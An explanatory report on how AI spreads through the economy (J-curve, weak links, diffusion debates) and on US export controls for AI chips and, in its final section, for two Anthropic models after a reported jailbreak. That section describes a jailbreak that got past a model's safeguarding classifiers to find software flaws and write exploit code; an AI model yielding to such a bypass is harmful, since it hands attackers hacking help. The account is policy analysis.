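Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this affects measured productivity. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but when staff spend months redesigning their work around it, the statistics mostly show people being paid and producing less.

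Imagine a firm whose 100 employees each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. When the firm adopts AI, ten employees spend the first year retraining colleagues and rewriting procedures.

- In the first year the firm sells $9 million of output. Its measured productivity has fallen by 10%, although it has also built something that cost $1 million and will last.
- Two years later the new procedures help the same 100 people produce $11 million. Measured productivity has risen by 22% from its low point. Some of that is really the return on the earlier investment, which the statisticians never counted.

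On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. The firm's gains really were delayed, but measured productivity was too low in the early years and too high in the later ones.

The economists use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its training and procedures. The version published three years later, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), finds that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once the hidden investment connected with computers and software is counted. Share prices are an uncertain guide, though, because investors also pay more for firms with monopoly power and are sometimes too optimistic.

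The J-curve may not explain much of the current gap for AI. It applies when firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, but most of the executives in the surveys described earlier used AI lightly, and most adopters had put little of their own capital into it. Bontadini and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, find that the price of AI has fallen fast enough to suggest wide use in the coming years. But their estimates of how firms respond to prices are consistent with the economy having invested too little in organisation so far. If that is right, many firms have barely begun the investment that the J-curve describes.

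### Weak links

Suppose a lawyer spends five hours drafting a contract and five hours negotiating it. AI makes the drafting ten times faster. The job now takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 hours instead of 10, so the lawyer works only 1.8 times faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

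| Share of the work AI does | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, making the AI another ten times better hardly helps. Larger gains come from automating more of the job, as in the lower rows.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold everything else back *weak links*. How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI does tasks worth a share *p* of GDP infinitely well, and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

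(1 / (1 − p))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The last column of the table uses σ = 1/2. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at that value free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti think σ is lower, around 0.3, in which case automating half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only about 18%. If σ were 0.75, the same automation would more than triple GDP. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI.

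Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on them as they got cheaper. Growth over a longer period supports the same conclusion. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), summarising another essay by Jones, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet spread.

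Weak links don't permanently rule out fast growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. Both simulations rest on an estimate of how many tasks firms have automated since 1950, which they got by querying ChatGPT and describe as "heroic". If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the inferred minimum for machines' yearly advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

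Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises a more general objection. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them up. The model also has no digital workers who could take over tasks that now need a person, and it doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the model's fastest case, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. These are reasonable doubts about the dates, but the arithmetic still holds as long as there is necessary work AI can't do. The disagreement is about how long that will be.

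AI could cause harm quickly even if its economic benefits arrive slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may speed up the risks, since a chain breaks if someone damages a single link. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could add little to GDP and still let one person hack the financial system.

### Always eighteen months behind

A delay that was tolerable with an older technology can leave a firm far behind with AI. Suppose a firm chooses an AI tool, puts it through legal and security reviews, trains its staff, and has it in use after 18 months. METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, has lately doubled every 3.6 months. In 18 months it doubles

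18 / 3.6 = 5 times, and 2⁵ = 32.

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the firm chose its tool, the best model now does 32-hour tasks. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same firm moving at the same speed would have started using its tool when the best model could do only about six-hour tasks.

A firm that rents its AI may do better than this, because the supplier can replace the model without anyone having to start again. But the firm will still have designed its training and checks for a system that could do an hour's work. If a firm is always 18 months late, its tools improve just as fast as the best ones, so the ratio stays at 32 rather than growing. A large gap is therefore compatible with very rapid adoption.

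### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too.

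They divide the process into four stages. A talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Products that work in tests prove unreliable in use |
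| Adoption | People start using the products | Individuals build simple apps | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Diffusion | Organisations and laws adapt | Software personalised for each user | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

The later stages also slow down the earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of games against itself to surpass every human chess player, with self-driving cars, which have taken about twenty years. A chess program can practise inside a computer, but developers of self-driving cars have to run them on real roads and fix what goes wrong before they can safely deploy more. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is more like driving than chess.

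They expect the longest delays where mistakes can kill people. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The case is a good argument for testing medical AI slowly, but because the tool didn't work, it is a weaker example of how the economy delays using AI that does.

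In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning or "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss the popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months as evidence of diffusion, because enough publicity will get curious people to try a product, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

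Critics have raised several objections to the theory. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt to an existing job, so firms wouldn't need to rebuild the job around it as they rebuilt factories around the electric motor. Start-ups that ignore the usual caution might also drive slower firms out of business, as Uber did to taxi companies. The essay's answer is that regulation, liability and fear of a backlash will restrain such firms. That seems right for hospitals but much less convincing for advertising agencies, where a bad draft does little harm.

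oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to go from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, objects that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say little in *AI as Normal Technology* about AI that improves itself. They reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the AI system, such as the need for experiments, approvals and reorganisation. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. Five months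 later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that coding models made the company's own work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% half a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that their central claim is so weak as to be almost a tautology: AI produces benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Few people would argue with that, but it is compatible with use lagging by two years or by thirty, and their critics dispute the theory's estimate of decades. That estimate has to come from the history of other technologies or from data on how people use AI.

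### "Diffusion is cope"

Amodei agrees that diffusion takes time but thinks it will be much faster than it was for electricity. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why AI hadn't already changed the economy more. Amodei described two exponential curves, one for the models' ability and a second, which follows from the first, for their spread through the economy. He thinks both are fast but not instant.

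His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He also said that individual programmers and start-ups adopt products like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, many months before a big food company does. A programmer can install it in minutes. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then explain to managers how 3,000 developers will start using it.

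Patel answered that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He compared AI with a new employee. An AI system can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and every copy can share what one copy learns. Hiring a stranger is risky, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model can add as many more as it likes. Bringing in AI should therefore be easier than hiring people, yet companies around the world still pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel thinks that if AI could do the work, companies would already be using it.

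This is a strong argument, because firms put up with a lot of trouble when the reward is large enough. But it leaves out how much help employers get when they hire people. They have contracts, references, professional licences and courts, and they know roughly what mistakes a tired accountant makes. They have little of this for AI, and somebody has to build it.

Patel's experience supports the view that the models lack something. He had tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, which involve only text and should suit a language model well. The models' work was about a seven out of ten, and he still hired people because a person gets better over six months of working with him and a model doesn't. Amodei replied that a model can pick up much of the same knowledge by reading the relevant material each time, as coding tools do when they read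 a company's whole codebase. Patel thought programming was unusual because the code contains most of what a newcomer needs to know.

The two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Amodei said that AI able to match "a country of geniuses in a data center" did not exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. His claim about friction is mainly about what happens once such AI exists. He thought it might be one to two years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most.

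Amodei has also had to act on this uncertainty, because Anthropic must order data centres a year or two ahead. He said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for 2027 and sales came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less than his view of the technology alone would justify. He would have little reason to limit his orders if he were only blaming customers for slow sales, as people who sell AI have an interest in doing.

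### Telling friction from missing ability

Looking at people who face few barriers can help separate the two explanations. If friction is the main problem, freelancers and small firms should adopt AI quickly, since they have no procurement department. Programmers fit this prediction well, but small firms in general don't, because surveys find that larger firms are more likely to use AI. Small firms may lack the staff to experiment, which is also a kind of friction, but the pattern counts against the idea that bureaucracy is the main obstacle. Patel's experience also counts against it, because he can install whatever he likes.

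Some organisations don't use AI tools they have already bought. ICCN's *The deployment has already happened* (2026), a newsletter about intensive care, cites an audit of more than 1,200 medical AI devices cleared by American regulators, which found that hospitals routinely used fewer than 15% of the devices they had bought. Price and permission can't explain this, so the tools either fitted badly into the working day or didn't help enough, though the figure alone doesn't show which. Many of OpenAI's business customers had also never tried functions they were already paying for.

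Small inconveniences in a product can slow the use of AI that is already available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a switch that automatically chose when to use a thinking model, and use of those models rose sharply. People had been able to use thinking models for most of a year, and the main obstacle seems to have been having to choose them from a menu. However, some people who got one automatically may not have needed it.

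The most direct test is to give AI a whole job without organisational obstacles such as legal review or staff retraining. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects and Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work come close to this, and even the best models usually fell short. They failed because they lacked the ability, which is probably the main reason firms outside software haven't handed whole jobs to AI. However, scores on the freelance projects have risen very quickly, so this explanation may not hold for long.

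In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has found a particular ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiology also requires somebody to be liable for missed tumours.

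In everyday work the two explanations are often hard to separate. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes. AI drafts it in 6, but the analyst then needs 30 minutes to check it, so the work goes only 1.7 times faster. Company policy requires the checking because the drafts contain mistakes, though it looks like friction and a manager might blame the policy for being cautious. If the next model makes far fewer mistakes, the company can cut the checking, but it may take a while to notice that it can.

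## How have these ideas shaped export controls on AI chips?

American policy on AI chips draws on both ideas. Officials have tried to keep the most powerful chips away from China, much as they would bomb material. They have also wanted other countries to build their AI on American hardware. The balance between these aims has shifted several times since 2022.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

Training a frontier model takes data, methods and a great many specialised chips. Data and methods are information, so people can copy them as easily as encryption software. Chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can control them:

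- **Detection.** Large training runs need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. In 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world could draw more than 100 megawatts.
- **Exclusion.** Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same processing power at once.
- **Measurement.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Few suppliers.** One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

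Sastry and colleagues compare training a model on chips to enriching uranium, since the product of either may be safe or dangerous. They note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. This affects what export controls have to achieve, because a country can use imported chips to train one model after another until they wear out, whereas a country that has used up its imported reactor fuel has to go back to its supplier for more.

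Sastry and colleagues concede that the comparison with uranium has other limits. Uranium is radioactive, so border officials can detect it and inspectors can verify it by its known emissions. AI chips emit no such radiation. A more serious limit is that chip controls don't contain a model once its weights are released, since someone with moderate expertise can run it without the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues also expect better chips and methods to keep lowering the cost of any given capability. On this view, chip controls may do more to delay a country or group from getting a dangerous capability than to prevent it.

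Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Critics of such clubs worry that they would widen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, an old complaint about nuclear controls. The American chip controls have a narrower purpose than either Chips for Peace or nuclear controls. They mainly try to slow one rival that already has advanced AI, whereas nuclear controls try to stop any new country from getting the bomb.

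### Finding a number

The American controls came before most of this theory. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It argued that China could use them to design weapons and speed up military decisions. This argument relied on the narrow, civil-military meaning of dual-use. BIS acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked the change.

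An export control needs a specification, as enrichment controls have a percentage of uranium-235. For chips, the main one is now *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (length of the numbers involved, in bits).

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had a leading model called the A100. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but was legal to sell because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

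In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of communication speed. A chip now fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if it also packed enough performance into each square millimetre. The second condition stops manufacturers from avoiding the controls by dividing a restricted chip into smaller ones. A lower tier of controls started at a TPP of 2,400 for many chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule also required licences to sell restricted chips to certain foreign companies, including those headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

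| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025; allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Restricted until January 2026; now case by case |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Restricted |

The H20 shows a problem with judging a chip by one number. It calculates far more slowly than the H200 but reads data from its memory about five-sixths as fast. Training depends heavily on calculation speed, while running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, so the H20 was poor for training a frontier model but rather good for running one. The share of uranium-235 is a much better measure of a uranium sample's usefulness to bomb designers than calculation speed is of a chip's usefulness for AI.

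### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued a worldwide rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in which "diffusion" meant the spread of chips and models to other countries. In the official summary in the Federal Register, BIS promised "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", so the rule was meant to spread American technology as well as restrict it.

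The rule sorted countries into three groups. Officials would normally approve sales to 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan, and refuse sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve sales up to that amount and refuse sales beyond it. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the allowance was the same whatever the country's size.

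The H100, the usual chip for training at the time, had the same TPP as the H200, so the allowance came to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 50,000 chips.

If those chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That was also the amount of training computation at which the rule would start to control a model's weights. A country in the middle group could therefore have trained such a model, and then another, if it put its whole allowance into one cluster.

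BIS controlled model weights for the first time, under a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. The entry covered only *closed-weight* models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, so companies could still publish weights for anyone to download. It could have discouraged a company from copying its best model to a data centre in a restricted country, but it did not address the problem that most worried Sastry and colleagues.

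Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. In the announcement, the department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. The department also gave as a reason that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Industry and several friendly governments had also protested against the rule.

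However, the rule stayed in the official code of regulations for another 18 months because nobody completed the steps to remove it. This left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies used the uncertainty to obtain Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, which include the B200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that the 2023 requirement for companies headquartered in China had been in force all along.

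### Selling to China again

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales to China. It reversed the decision in July, and the following month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 too, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the government's share would be 25% this time. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), an H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as an H20.

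The H200 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaces an expectation of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, but it doesn't guarantee a licence. The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and that China will receive no more than half as many as the United States does. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS calls the chips "commercially available" and justifies the sales as a way to secure American leadership in AI, but its system of counting, capping and testing them is somewhat like nuclear inspection.

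### "Nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Five days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attacked the decision in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In the longer version in eWeek's *Davos 2026*, the seller also brags that Boeing made the casings. The joke was about the idea that America gains influence when other countries use its products. Amodei also disputed that idea in a panel discussion at the forum, Analytics India Magazine reports.

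Amodei has a commercial interest in export controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want more chips. But he was also criticising a company that had recently announced plans to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Nvidia and the administration had already made the opposite case. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, called the export controls a failure, saying they had cost American companies sales and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Two months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended selling H20 chips to China by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Both men treated chips as commercial goods that give the seller influence over the buyer.

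Amodei's comparison is poor if taken literally, because China already has nuclear weapons and good AI developers, and a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to a bomb. The comparison works only if advanced AI will soon give a country power comparable to that of a nuclear arsenal, and a shortage of chips is what keeps China from getting it. Amodei believes both. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports his view that AI may soon concentrate unprecedented intelligence in data centres controlled by individual states. He also told the Davos audience that America was "many years ahead" in making chips. The claim about chips has decent support, but the claim about power is a forecast. If AI is more like the combustion engine, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, selling H200s is more like selling very good machine tools to a rival.

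Supporters of selling American chips to China say both that China will manage without them and that the sales keep China dependent, two claims that are hard to reconcile. If Chinese chips are nearly as good, the sales do little harm but also bring little influence. The sales could create dependence if Chinese chips are much worse, but they would then also give Chinese developers something they badly need.

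These claims are compatible if the effects come at different times. Each H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, doesn't get, and programmers who know Nvidia's software are reluctant to learn another system. By selling the chips, America would accept better Chinese models now in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry later. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Huawei's sales in ten years won't matter much to someone who expects superintelligence within two, but they might matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

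China's government can also influence how dependent its companies become on American chips. After H20 sales resumed in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The influence argument is more convincing for countries such as Brazil, which have no serious chip industry to protect, and these countries most resented the AI Diffusion Rule's allowances.

### Renting chips abroad

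A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, train a model on them and download the weights without any chip entering China. Enriched uranium, by contrast, has to be shipped to the customer. Sastry and colleagues are right that a chip's owner can exclude other people from using it, but data centres make their money by renting chips out.

BIS tried to close this route in November 2026. Its new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined total for data centres that work as one system. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips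 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their theoretical speed and with 16-bit numbers, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so

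6 × 10²⁴ / (3 × 10¹⁷) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 230 days.

Under the limit, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, so Chinese companies could run ordinary services abroad but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The rule came soon after a scandal broke. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The treasury secretary said the Commerce Department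 had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China. Even so, the announcement repeats the government's commitment to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that until 2026, export control law applied to AI almost entirely through chips. In June of that year, the Commerce Department also used the law against two of Anthropic's models.

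### What the controls have achieved

Smugglers have taken many chips past the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over about three years. The wide range suggests that officials cannot count chips as accurately as they count uranium. A few firms make most of the chips, but finished chips pass through distributors, server makers and data centres in many countries, where they are far harder to track.

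Chinese manufacturers haven't yet replaced the chips that the controls block. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, still describes Chinese chip technology as maturing. Huang may be right that the controls gave China a stronger reason to build its own chips, but China had made self-sufficiency a national goal years before 2022, so it is hard to know how much difference the controls made.

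The effect on Chinese models looks real but modest so far. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind put China's technology just months behind America's, as Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports. Ahmed wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A lag of a few months matters more than it used to, because capability is growing faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer nine months behind has models that can handle tasks only about one-sixth as long:

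2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7.

The most direct evidence about the new rule comes from people inside Chinese companies. Moonshot, a leading developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The estimate comes from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect, and describes the worst case. But it suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, and that Chinese chips couldn't quickly make up for losing them.

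Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources said that the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later, but the model was already late before the rule could have had much effect. The same source partly blames the delay on American companies' defences against *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If that is right, Chinese developers have been keeping up partly by learning from American models, and chip controls don't stop them from querying those models.

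## Can access to an AI model be controlled as an export?

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but people can still use models that others have trained. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted that too, requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes this as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

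### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

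On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covers companies incorporated abroad and, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

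Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A website can usually guess what country a visitor is in from their internet address, but that wouldn't identify a French citizen living in Ohio. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

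On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the order. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. Export officials mainly consider who will receive an item, and they could vet a short list of organisations much more easily than the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5.

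### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he didn't explain how. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a "cyber weapon" and called the order a last resort.

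Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The method had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could do too.

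These comparisons are the best part of Anthropic's case, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. They also show a limit of the order, since an American export control can't take a Chinese model off the market. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon reported. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official who learned of one minor way around those safeguards could reasonably worry about more serious ones. Anthropic replies that thousands of hours of testing had found no *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, although it expects someone to find one eventually.

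The government hasn't published an analysis that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

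Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This looks suspicious but doesn't prove much, since the government lifted the order in under three weeks and that same month persuaded OpenAI to limit a release.

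### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an *"is informed" letter*. In such a letter, BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something, and the requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern sales to particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

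Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is an export regulation, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets officials require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries. The section defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain certain kinds of military equipment in support of a military intelligence organisation. Officials start from a presumption that they will refuse the licence.

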